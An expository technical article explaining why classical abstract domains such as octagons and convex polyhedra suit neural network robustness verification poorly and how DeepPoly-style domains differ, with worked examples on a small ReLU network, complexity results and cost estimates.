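# Why polyhedra and octagons fit neural networks poorly, and what DeepPoly-style abstract domains changed

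## Abstract domains, and what is to be proved about a network

Static analysis automatically derives facts about a program without running it. Compilers use it to find safe optimisations, and makers of critical software use it to show that whole classes of error cannot occur. Much of it rests on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser works through the program once, using a description of all possible inputs instead of a single input. A trained neural network is a sequence of arithmetic instructions, so the method also applies to networks in principle, and since about 2018 researchers have used it to prove that a network gives the same answer for every small change to an input. The descriptions that worked well for ordinary programs suited networks poorly, so researchers built new ones, such as DeepPoly in 2019.

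### How an analyser covers every run at once

Suppose a program has two variables, x3 and x4, which can hold certain pairs of values at a given line of code. An analyst wants to know the set of all these pairs, but it is usually infinite. The analyser therefore stores an abstract element, which is a short description of a set that contains every pair that can occur and possibly some that cannot. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions together with the rules for computing with them.

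The simplest abstract domain is the interval domain, or box domain, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The monograph *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Suppose the pair (x3, x4) can only be (0, 1) or (3, −9). The smallest box containing both points has x3 in [0, 3] and x4 in [−9, 1], but it also contains points that never occur, such as (1, 0).

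Every operation in the program needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns the description before the operation into a description after it. For a sum, the interval rule adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds, so [1, 5] plus [100, 200] gives [101, 205]. A negative coefficient swaps the bounds, so [a, b] minus [c, d] gives [a − d, b − c]. Networks also need a rule for the ReLU, the function max(0, x). Since this function never decreases, the rule applies it to both bounds, and [−9, 1] becomes [0, 1].

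The requirement on all such rules is soundness, meaning that they never leave out a value that can occur. Write γ(a) for the set that the abstract element a describes. A transformer F for an operation f is sound if, for every a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a)).

A rule is sound if applying the real operation to any element of the old set gives a result in the new set. A chain of sound rules is also sound, so proving the rule for each kind of instruction sound is enough to justify the analysis of a program of any length. If the final description excludes a bad outcome, that outcome is impossible, but a bad outcome it includes may also be impossible, because the description can contain outcomes the program never produces.

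An analysis is more precise when it includes fewer extra values, but steps that are precise individually may not be precise when combined. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, shows this with a network that computes y = −x and then x + y, so its output is always zero. For x in [0, 1], the interval rules give y in [−1, 0] and then a sum in [−1, 1]. Both steps are as tight as intervals allow, but a box cannot record that y is the negative of x, so the second rule has to allow for every combination of the two.

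A relational domain does have a place for such facts, at a price. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes the usual trade: convex polyhedra often improve precision but are expensive, while intervals scale better and give looser bounds. Intervals are very cheap indeed, at roughly the work of two ordinary evaluations of the network. (For ordinary programs a domain also needs a join, which merges the descriptions from two branches, and often a widening, a deliberate coarsening that makes the analysis of a loop stop.)

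### Layers, local robustness and the margin

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b). In the affine part, Ax + b, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds a constant. The layer then applies f, which acts on each neuron separately if it is a ReLU. A network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous one's output as its input. A classifier has one output per class and assigns the class whose output is largest.

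It is less obvious what to prove about a neural network. As Bollig remarks, nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. But we can state mathematically that small changes to a picture should not change its class.

Local robustness is defined for an input that the network classifies correctly, say as class k, and a region around that input. The network is locally robust on the region if it assigns class k to every input in it. A common choice of region is every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. This gives one interval per pixel, so the region is a box. Testing cannot prove robustness because there are too many images to try. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images.

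For an input x in the region and another class j, the margin is

N(x)_k − N(x)_j,

the correct class's output minus the other's. Robustness holds exactly when every such margin is positive on the whole region. With ten classes there are nine margins, and a verifier looks for a lower bound above zero for each.

This property is modest because it covers only the inputs near one given input, and a useless network that assigns every input the same class would satisfy it. The same methods can handle other conditions on inputs and outputs, but researchers have studied robustness most.

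### Intervals on a small network

A network small enough to analyse by hand comes from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepPoly. It has two inputs, which one can think of as an image with two pixels, then two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The weights are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic readable. With a separate variable for the affine step and for the ReLU of each neuron, the network is a program of ten assignments, which run in the order of their numbers, from x3 to x12:

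| Neuron | Affine step | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, first neuron | x3 = x1 + x2 | x5 = max(0, x3) |
| First hidden layer, second neuron | x4 = x1 − x2 | x6 = max(0, x4) |
| Second hidden layer, first neuron | x7 = x5 + x6 | x9 = max(0, x7) |
| Second hidden layer, second neuron | x8 = x5 − x6 | x10 = max(0, x8) |
| Output for the first class | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 | none |
| Output for the second class | x12 = x10 | none |

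Both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The network predicts the first class when x11 is greater than x12, and the task is to prove that it does so for every input in the square. For example, on the input (0.5, 0.25), x5 is 0.75 and x6 is 0.25, so x9 is 1 and x10 is 0.5. The outputs x11 and x12 are then 2.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 2.

The property is true. The margin x11 − x12 equals (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10, which simplifies to x9 + 1. Because x9 is the output of a ReLU, it cannot be negative, so the margin is always at least 1.

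The interval domain fails to find this. Here are the bounds it gives, next to the values that really occur:

| Variable | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| margin x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

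Interval analysis first loses precision at x7, where its upper bound is 4. The sum x5 + x6 could reach 4 only if both were 2, but x5 is 2 only at the input (1, 1), and x6 is 2 only at (1, −1). When both ReLUs pass their inputs, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Otherwise, at least one of x5 and x6 is 0, so the sum is again at most 2. The interval bound is 4 instead of 2 because it ignores that x5 and x6 depend on the same two pixels.

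That loss is harmless here because it only inflates upper bounds. The proof fails because the lower bound on the margin is −1. The subtraction rule gets this bound by subtracting the largest x12, which requires x10 to be 2, from the smallest x11, which is 1 and requires x10 to be 0. No run of the network can have x10 equal to both 0 and 2.

Two small calculations confirm that this is the whole cause. Subtracting the true output ranges, [1, 5] and [0, 2], still gives a lower bound of −1, so knowing each output's range exactly would not have helped. Cancelling x10 before applying the interval rules reduces the margin to x9 + 1, which lies in [1, 5] even with the loose interval [0, 4] for x9, and the proof succeeds. Singh and colleagues get the same −1 when they subtract the separate output ranges computed by their own, more precise domain, and they avoid it by bounding x11 − x12 as a single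 expression.

Intervals are enough for this network if the analyst folds the final subtraction into the last layer, but in general this fixes only the last step. Between hidden layers, the ReLUs prevent the same simplification, as with x5 and x6 above. In a fully connected network, every neuron in a layer depends on all the neurons in the layer before, so an interval analysis of a deep network can lose shared dependencies at many points.

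### Why anyone approximates

An exact method splits the problem into cases, each of which fixes whether every ReLU passes its input or outputs zero. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is affine within each case. Checking whether a margin can drop to zero or below then means solving a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming does in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n cases, so the small network, which has four ReLUs, has at most 16.

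*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Its solver splits into cases only when it must. Katz and colleagues also argued that no such strategy can be fast on every network. The general problem is to decide whether some input that meets given linear constraints leads to an output that meets others, and it is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked quickly with the help of a short certificate, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

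The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the 3-SAT problem one has a list of clauses, each consisting of three true-or-false statements, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one statement in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

A clause's value is 1 if any of its three literals is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values equals the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could decide whether the network's output can reach that number could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

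The original argument had holes, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force them to behave like 0 or 1, and the part that should have done this let other values through. Their replacement computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also changed the certificate. A violating input might in principle need too many digits to write down, whereas the list of which ReLUs are active is always short, and a linear program does the rest. It follows that the problem is polynomial if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The difficulty sits in the ReLUs, in other words, and affine maps alone would be easy.

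Deciding whether a violating input exists is the problem in NP. Proving robustness means showing that none exists, which is the complementary problem, in coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) make this distinction in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* and show that verification is coNP-hard. Their result holds even for networks with two layers and one output, over any input region with nonempty interior, so shrinking the region does not remove the hardness in general. Narrowing the network does not remove it either, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for feedforward ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

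These are all worst-case results. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested whether they depend on exact weights by adding small random noise to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, there is still no exact verifier whose expected running time is polynomial for every starting network. Soltanalian notes that this does not make typical trained networks hard to verify; how hard those are is an empirical question. Still, the theorems rule out a fast exact method that works for every network, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that practical verifiers need heuristics or specially built networks to finish in reasonable time.

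So most verifiers for large networks are sound but incomplete, which means they sometimes return "unknown" for a property that holds, as the interval domain did above. The choice of abstract domain largely determines how often that happens and how much computation each result takes.

### The charge against polyhedra and octagons

Intervals failed because they are non-relational. Static analysis had already used relational domains for decades, and two of them seem like natural alternatives. Octagons can bound the sum or difference of any two variables, and convex polyhedra allow any linear inequality over any number of variables.

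Singh and colleagues write in their 2025 monograph that classical domains, such as polyhedra and octagons, are "not well suited for DNN verification" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Their reason is that networks, unlike traditional programs, have "a large number of non-linear assignments but typically do not have loops".

The first half of that reason is easy to see in the small network, where four of the ten assignments are ReLUs. A large network has thousands of ReLUs. If a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, its graph is bent, so no single linear equation describes it.

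The second half is more puzzling. Loops are the hard part of analysing an ordinary program, so a program without them should be easier for any domain to analyse, old or new. The point is probably that the classical domains include machinery for loops that a network never uses. That would make the machinery superfluous, but a further argument is needed to show that it does any harm. The monograph offers both features only as examples, in two sentences of its introduction and without measurements. It also says "typically", which allows for recurrent networks, where the same layer runs again for each item in a sequence.

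## Writing the network as a program, and what differs

Classical domains are said to fit neural networks poorly because networks differ from ordinary programs, and writing both in the same notation makes the differences easier to see. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues write a layered network as a list of assignments of four kinds: affine steps, ReLUs, the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and max pooling, which takes the largest of several neurons. A convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across an image, can be written as affine steps because each of its outputs is a weighted sum. A classical analyser could analyse the ten assignments of the small network as written.

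### No loops, so nothing to widen

A loop makes an analyser go over the same lines again and again. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, gives a program that starts with A = 0 and B = 0 and adds 1 to both for as long as A is below 100. For the point just before the test, the analyser has to store one description that covers every visit. On the first visit both variables are in [0, 0]. One round of the loop body moves them to [1, 1], and the join of this with the stored interval is [0, 1]. Further rounds give:

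| Visit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 103 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

The range for A stops growing at [0, 100] because the loop body runs only when A is at most 99. The analyser reaches a fixpoint when another round adds nothing new for any variable, and the stored description then covers any number of iterations. In this loop it never reaches one, because no test limits B.

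Widening deals with this by setting any bound that is still changing to infinity. If the analyser widens on the second visit, both intervals become [0, ∞). The test limits A to [0, 99] at the start of the next round, which ends with A in [1, 100] and B in [1, ∞). The stored intervals already contain both results, so the analyser can stop. One more round without widening tightens A to [0, 100], but B keeps its infinite upper bound even though its actual final value is 100.

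Octagons can recover the missing fact. The difference A − B is 0 on every visit, so its bounds never change and widening keeps them. Since A is 100 when the loop ends, B must be 100 too. Relational domains are very good at recovering such facts, but the procedure needs a join, a widening, and an inclusion test fast enough to run on every round.

A network needs none of this. The analyser applies ten transformers to the small network, one for each of x3 to x12, and is finished. (Recurrent networks do reuse a layer, but Albarghouthi points out that the length of the input fixes the number of rounds in advance, so one can write them all out.)

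Octagons and polyhedra have operations for handling loops, which go unused when the network is written as straight-line code. A new domain designed for such code can use descriptions that are hard to join, widen or compare, as long as they can be propagated well through layers.

### An if-statement for every ReLU

A programmer might write x5 = max(0, x3) as an if-statement that sets x5 to x3 if x3 is positive and to 0 otherwise. Only one branch matters when x3 keeps the same sign over the whole region. If the neuron is unstable, x3 can take either sign, so a classical analyser copies its current description, adds x3 ≥ 0 to one copy and x3 ≤ 0 to the other, applies each branch's assignment to its copy, and joins the results.

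The join is usually the operation that takes the most computation in a domain, according to *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2018). In one of the paper's octagon examples, the join combines a branch that ends with u ≤ 2 and v ≤ 1 with another that ends with u ≤ 1 and v ≤ 3. The analyser first works out the inequalities that these imply, so u + v is at most 3 in the first branch and at most 4 in the second. It then keeps the larger bound for each expression, which gives u ≤ 2, v ≤ 3 and u + v ≤ 4. A box would allow u + v to reach 5.

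The analyser could also skip the join and follow each path separately, as an exact method does. Only unstable neurons split a path, so k of them give up to 2^k paths. In the small network, x3, x4 and x8 can take either sign but x7 is never negative, so the limit drops from 16 to eight. Only five of these paths occur. For instance, if x3 is positive and x4 is not, then x6 is 0 and x8 equals x5, which is positive, so only one branch of the ReLU on x8 is possible. Five paths are easy to follow, but each further unstable neuron can double the number. Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Static Analysis in Disjunctive Numerical Domains*, Sankaranarayanan, Ivancic and colleagues warn that keeping alternatives apart can make an analysis need exponentially more computation.

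They also note that joining into one convex description makes the analysis fail in many common cases. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. For the ReLU on x3, the pairs (x3, x5) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both occur, so a convex description that covers both must also contain their midpoint (0, 1), even though the ReLU of 0 is 0. This limitation applies to every convex domain, including octagons, polyhedra and DeepPoly.

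A domain for networks can at least avoid the copying and merging by treating max(0, x) as one operation with its own rule. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) explains that DeepPoly's abstract transformer adds a description of the new neuron and leaves the descriptions of all other neurons unchanged.

A ReLU network can be non-linear overall, but it is affine along each path, as is any loop-free program whose assignments and tests are affine. Static analysts have run octagons and polyhedra on code with such branches for decades. Networks are unusual in how many branches they have and how closely these follow one another. In a hidden layer with ReLUs, half of the assignments are conditionals, and in a fully connected network each conditional tests a sum over the entire previous layer.

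No finite number of linear pieces can reproduce sigmoid or tanh exactly. Non-linear operations are a problem even for domains made for networks. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), DeepPoly loses precision on those in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that multiplies activations together.

### Sums over a whole layer

A statement in an ordinary program mostly involves a few variables. In a fully connected layer that reads an MNIST image, every neuron takes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and the weights are numbers like 0.031. The classical domains differ in which inequalities they can hold, and most of them allow only shapes that are common in programs. To show that an array access is safe, for example, an analyser has to prove that the index is smaller than the array's length, which takes two variables with coefficients 1 and −1. The table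 compares five relational domains from the survey by Singh and colleagues on two affine steps, one from the small network and one with more realistic weights:

| Domain | Inequalities it can hold | x3 = x1 + x2 | x3 = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones | x − y ≤ c | no | no |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | no | no |
| Two variables per inequality | a·x + b·y ≤ c | no | no |
| Octahedra | any number of variables, coefficients −1, 0 or 1 | yes | no |
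| Polyhedra | any linear inequality | yes | yes |

Octagon constraints can involve at most two variables, so they can't represent even x3 = x1 + x2. Octahedra can represent every affine step of the small network, but only because all its weights are 1, −1 or 0. With trained weights, polyhedra are the only domain in the table that can represent an affine step exactly.

The polyhedra libraries that Singh and colleagues compared in 2018 have a further problem with such weights because they store coefficients as 64-bit integers. When a number grows too large, the analyser replaces the whole description with one that allows all values. The Parma Polyhedra Library, a standard implementation, had 58 such overflows across 13 ordinary benchmark programs. Scaling up a network's weights can turn them into integers, but a standard 32-bit weight has 24 significant bits, so a product of three can need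 72. An analysis that combines a few layers would probably overflow constantly. DeepPoly uses floating-point coefficients instead.

### Online decomposition, and why one layer defeats it

One could object that polyhedra also looked impractical for large programs until a better implementation appeared. That implementation came from Singh, Püschel and Vechev, who built ELINA, a fast library for octagons and polyhedra, and are three of the four people behind DeepPoly. Their 2017 paper, *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, reports speedups of two to five orders of magnitude on all its larger benchmarks. The new analysis often took seconds where earlier code ran out of memory or was still running after four hours.

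The method behind this is online decomposition, which relies on most variables being unrelated to each other at any point in a typical program. The analyser sorts the variables into blocks, so that inequalities only connect variables in the same block, and works on each block separately. "Online" means that it updates the blocks during the analysis. Suppose the blocks are {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}, and the next statement is c = a + b. This statement involves variables from the first two blocks, so the analyser merges them into {a, b, c, d} and leaves {e, f} unchanged. The assignment also overwrites the old value of c, which removes the connection between c and d, so the analyser can often split d off again. For the standard operations, this method is as precise as describing all the variables together.

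Singh and colleagues give detailed figures for the 2018 version. The programs below are three Linux drivers and, in the last row, a control-flow benchmark. The block columns give the size of the largest block, which the team recorded after every join:

| Program | Most variables at once | Largest block, maximum | Largest block, average | Time without decomposition | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
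| staging_vt6656 | 675 | 25 | 4 | over 4 hours | 0.5 s |
| usb_core_main0 | 365 | 60 | 11 | 4,003 s | 29 s |
| net_ppp | 218 | 51 | 28 | 10,530 s | 891 s |
| p13_l53 | 1,631 | 26 | 10 | out of memory | 25 s |

Running time depends much more on block size than on the number of variables, since the slowest polyhedra operation can take time exponential in the size of a block. The driver staging_vt6656 has three times as many variables as net_ppp, yet its analysis is about 1,800 times faster. Singh (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning*, says that ELINA analyses large Linux drivers with more than 500 variables in a few seconds. That is true, but it depends on those variables falling into small blocks.

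In a fully connected network, the blocks merge until one contains every variable. The assignment x3 = x1 + x2 puts x1, x2 and x3 in one block, and x4 = x1 − x2 adds x4. Each later assignment reads a variable already in the block, so by the end it contains all twelve variables. With an MNIST image, the first neuron of the first layer already produces a block of 785 variables, whereas the largest block in any of the 13 benchmark programs had 79. Decomposition remains correct for such a network, but with every variable in one block, the analysis takes as much computation as it would without decomposition.

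Convolutional layers do not help much, even though each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. Neighbouring patches usually overlap, and one shared pixel is enough to fuse two blocks, so the fusion spreads across the image. Deleting old layers does not help much either. An analyser could drop x1 and x2 once it has dealt with x3 and x4, but x3 and x4 would still be related because their sum can never exceed 2.

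Blocks in a network also have fewer ways to shrink. In the example with c and d, the split was possible because the program overwrote c, and a network never overwrites a neuron. Networks also lack loops, where widening is applied. Singh, Püschel and Vechev observed in *Making Numerical Program Analysis Fast* (2015) that octagons tend to fill up with inequalities during an analysis, and that widening can remove them by setting their bounds to infinity. The lack of loops therefore does some harm to the classical domains, because it removes one of the things that keep their descriptions small.

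Size is another difference. The same thesis by Singh presents ERAN, an analyser with a domain designed for networks, and reports that it handles tens of thousands of neurons within a few seconds. By 2025, according to Singh and colleagues, custom domains had scaled to a million neurons or to more than 100 layers. These numbers are not directly comparable with ELINA's 500 variables, because the two tools prove different things with different precision. It is more informative to compare a block of 79 variables with one that contains the whole network.

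### One assignment per neuron, and no lattice

A network program assigns each variable exactly once and computes it only from lower-numbered variables. This makes the program easier to analyse, whereas the structural features described so far mostly make it harder.

In ordinary code, a statement such as x = x + 1 makes every stored fact about x out of date, so a classical transformer has to find and rewrite all the inequalities that mention x. (Compilers often rename variables so that each has a single assignment in the text, but an assignment inside a loop still runs many times.) A network computes each neuron only once, so facts about a neuron never go out of date and an analyser can record them once. DeepPoly also uses the fixed order of the neurons. It bounds each neuron only in terms of earlier ones, so repeatedly replacing neurons by their bounds must end at the inputs.

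Because networks have no loops, their abstract domains can also do without a lattice structure. Octagons and polyhedra normally each form a lattice, so any two descriptions have a smallest description that contains both, which an ideal join computes, and a largest one that both contain, called the meet. Singh and colleagues note that the popular domains for networks typically do not form a lattice, and that a set of values typically has no smallest description in them.

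DeepPoly has no best description of the ReLU on x3 because it allows each neuron only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. Both x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≥ x3 are correct lower bounds. Using only x5 ≥ 0 leaves in the impossible pair (x3, x5) = (1, 0), while using only x5 ≥ x3 excludes that pair but allows (−1, −1), which is also impossible. Keeping both bounds would be more precise than keeping either one alone.

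The lack of a smallest description or a best rule would make a program with loops much harder to analyse, because the analyser has to merge descriptions at every loop head and check whether the result has stopped growing. A network analysis runs once from the inputs to the outputs. It starts from a box, which DeepPoly can represent exactly, applies one sound rule after another, and checks whether the margins are positive. These steps are sound even without a smallest description or a best rule.

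Classical analysers are also less strict about this than the theory suggests. Singh and colleagues point out that no numerical domain has a best widening, and that standard octagon implementations often use an approximation because the best transformers take too much computation.

An analyser that gives up best descriptions may have several sound rules to choose from, none better than the others everywhere. It then has to pick one by a heuristic, such as the smallest area between the bounds. The choice can change the final bounds, and therefore whether the proof of robustness succeeds.

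## Trying octagons and convex polyhedra

An analyst who has written a network as a list of assignments can give the list to an existing octagon or polyhedra analyser. On the small network, both domains get tighter bounds than DeepPoly. With trained weights and larger networks, octagons become imprecise, although the amount of computation they need stays predictable. Polyhedra remain precise, but the computation can grow extremely fast.

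### The octagon matrix

Octagons were developed for ordinary software. Miné (2004), in *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, presented them as a compromise between intervals and polyhedra in both precision and the computing resources they need. They helped the analyser Astrée prove that the fly-by-wire software of the Airbus A340 and A380 has no run-time errors.

An octagon over n variables holds an upper bound on x + y, x − y, −x + y and −x − y for every pair of variables, and a lower and an upper bound on each variable, which makes 2n² bounds, or 288 for the twelve variables of the small network. The analyser stores them in a difference-bound matrix, a table of constraints of the form u − v ≤ c with one row and one column per variable. To express sums as differences, it gives each variable x two rows and two columns, one for x and one for −x, so the matrix is 2n by 2n. The constraint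 x + y ≤ c becomes a bound of c on the difference between x and −y, and x ≤ b becomes a bound of 2b on the difference between x and −x. Every two-variable constraint appears twice, because the difference between x and −y equals the difference between y and −x.

Many constraints are only implicit at first. If x − y ≤ 1 and y − z ≤ 2, then x − z ≤ 3, even if nobody has entered a bound for x − z. The analyser makes such consequences explicit with an operation called closure. It treats the matrix as a road map, with each entry as the length of a road, and looks for the shortest route between every two points. The standard method, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, takes each point k in turn and checks for every pair (i, j) whether the route through k is shorter:

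m(i, j) := min( m(i, j), m(i, k) + m(k, j) ).

With 2n points, this takes (2n)³ steps. A final pass combines the bounds on single variables, so that x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 give x + y ≤ 2. Both matrices must be closed before the join at every unstable ReLU, because the join compares them entry by entry and would lose any constraint that is only implicit in one of them.

By 2025, custom domains had reached networks with a million neurons. For a network with only 88,500 neurons and one variable per neuron, the matrix is 177,000 by 177,000. Its roughly 31 billion entries take up about 250 GB at 8 bytes each, or half that if the analyser stores each duplicated constraint once. One full closure takes 5.5 × 10^15 steps, which is more than six days at ten billion steps per second. If the affine step and the ReLU of each neuron get separate variables, as in the small network, the memory rises to 1 TB and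 the closure takes eight times as long.

An analyser needs much less memory and time if it keeps only two adjacent layers at a time. Deleting an older layer from a closed octagon loses no information about the other variables, because closure has already made explicit every constraint on them that the deleted constraints implied. If the 88,500 neurons formed ten equal layers, two of them would contain 17,700 neurons. The matrix would then need 10 GB, or 5 GB without duplicates, and a closure would take a little over an hour. The saving is smaller if the layers are unequal. If two adjacent layers contain half of all the neurons, the matrix still needs 63 GB.

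Memory alone therefore doesn't rule octagons out. Time is the bigger problem, since thousands of neurons may be unstable and each one changes the matrix. Incremental closure, which updates only what a new constraint affects, would help, but even reading the whole matrix once per unstable neuron is a lot of work.

### What octagons lose with a weight of 2

Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a program computes a = 2x and then c = a − 2x. The result is always 0. Interval analysis puts both a and 2x in [−2, 2], so it puts c in [−4, 4].

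An octagon cannot hold the equation a = 2x because of the coefficient 2. The tightest octagon around the possible pairs (x, a) has

- x in [−1, 1] and a in [−2, 2],
- a − x in [−1, 1], because a − x equals x,
- a + x in [−3, 3], because a + x equals 3x.

Since a − 2x equals (a − x) − x, it is at most 1 + 1 = 2 and, by the same argument, at least −2. Octagons therefore put c in [−2, 2], which is half as wide as the interval result, although c is always 0. A more precise rule for the second assignment would not help, because the point x = −1, a = 0 satisfies every constraint of the octagon and gives c = 2. A polyhedron can represent the constraint a = 2x, so it gives the exact value of c.

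### The small network, where octagons are exact

All weights in the small network are 1, −1 or 0, which suits octagons. Octagons cannot represent x3 = x1 + x2, but they can represent the constraints that follow for pairs of variables. The sum x3 + x4 equals 2·x1 and the difference x3 − x4 equals 2·x2, so both lie in [−2, 2]. These bounds confine the pair (x3, x4) to a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and the network can produce every pair in the diamond.

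The ReLUs output x5 and x6. If both pass their inputs, x5 + x6 equals x3 + x4, which is at most 2. If only one does, the sum is x3 or x4, which is also at most 2, and if neither does, the sum is 0. The join keeps the largest of these bounds, so the octagon contains x5 + x6 ≤ 2. This limits x7 to at most 2, its true maximum, whereas intervals gave an upper bound of 4.

The last layer computes x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, so x11 − x10 equals x9 + 1, which lies in [1, 3]. Since x12 is a copy of x10, the octagon also bounds the margin x11 − x12 to [1, 3], which is the exact range and proves robustness. The property to be proved is itself an octagon constraint, because a margin is a difference between two variables. Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021), in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, make the same point about zones, the simpler domain that bounds differences but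 not sums.

These results assume the best possible transformer for each assignment, and for affine assignments that is expensive. A new variable has four constraints with every variable already in the octagon and two bounds of its own, and the analyser may have to solve a linear program for each. Miné gives a cheaper rule in the tutorial. It bounds the new variable by interval arithmetic, and does the same for its sum and difference with each older variable after cancelling common terms. For x7 = x5 + x6 the rule finds x7 ≤ 4, x7 − x5 ≤ 2 and x7 − x6 ≤ 2. Closure adds the last two to x5 + x6 ≤ 2, which gives 2·x7 ≤ 6, so x7 is at most 3. The table compares the two versions:

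| Variable | Intervals | Octagons, cheaper rule | Octagons, best rules | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = a − 2x | [−4, 4] | [−3, 3] | [−2, 2] | 0 |
| x7 | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] | [1, 5] |
| margin x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues get [0, 3] for x7, [1, 5.5] for x11 and [1, 4] for the margin. The octagon rule that takes less computation happens to give the same three ranges, and the best octagon rules give tighter ones. The network's whole-number weights make the arithmetic easy to follow by hand, but they also make octagons look better than they would on a trained network.

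### Other weights and longer sums

How quickly does the precision go once the weights are not exactly 1 or −1? Goubault and colleagues use an example with y1 = 0.9·x1 + 1.1·x2 and y2 = 1.1·x1 − 0.9·x2, where both inputs again lie in [−1, 1]. The possible pairs (y1, y2) form a slightly rotated square. One can compare the domains by the area of the region that each of them allows:

| Domain | Area for (x3, x4), weights ±1 | Area for (y1, y2), weights ±0.9 and ±1.1 |
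|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 16 | 16 |
| Zones | 12 | 12.76 |
| Octagons | 8 | 9.52 |
| Exact set | 8 | 8.08 |

The octagon is now about 18% too large, which is tolerable for a single pair of neurons.

Octagons lose more precision on longer sums. If a hundred ReLU outputs can never total more than 1, a neuron in the next layer that adds them up can never exceed 1 either. But an octagon can constrain at most two outputs at a time, so it has x + y ≤ 1 for every pair and no constraint on the total. Setting all hundred outputs to ½ satisfies every constraint, so the octagon's upper bound on the total is 50. Intervals give 100, and a polyhedron gives 1. This is an extreme case, but it shows why success on a network with two neurons per layer, where sums have only two terms and bounds on pairs are enough, is little evidence of how octagons will do on a network with hundreds.

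Analyses of ordinary programs can tolerate more imprecision than robustness proofs. Miné's tutorial gives an example from control software, a loop whose output follows an input in [−128, 128] but may change by at most 16 per round. The output also stays in [−128, 128]. Polyhedra find this range, while intervals find no bound. The best range octagons can find is [−144, 144], because three of the assignments involve three variables each and octagons cannot represent them exactly. For showing that a number does not overflow, 144 is probably as good as 128. A robustness proof can fail because of a much smaller error, since the true margin may be barely positive.

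### A whole layer at once, and tropical polyhedra

A program analyser usually has to work through a program statement by statement. For a network, the analyser has all the weights of a layer in advance, and Goubault and colleagues use this to compute the tightest octagon for a whole affine layer directly. Suppose input j lies in [l_j, u_j], and two neurons have weights w_1j and w_2j and biases b_1 and b_2. The largest value of y1 + y2 is then

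b_1 + b_2 + Σ_j max( (w_1j + w_2j)·l_j, (w_1j + w_2j)·u_j ).

The formula adds the two rows of weights before it uses the intervals, so the parts of the weights that cancel don't loosen the bound. Subtracting the rows instead gives the bounds on differences, and similar formulas relate each neuron to each input. None of these formulas requires solving a linear program. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing the constraints between outputs takes about two billion multiplications, which is feasible.

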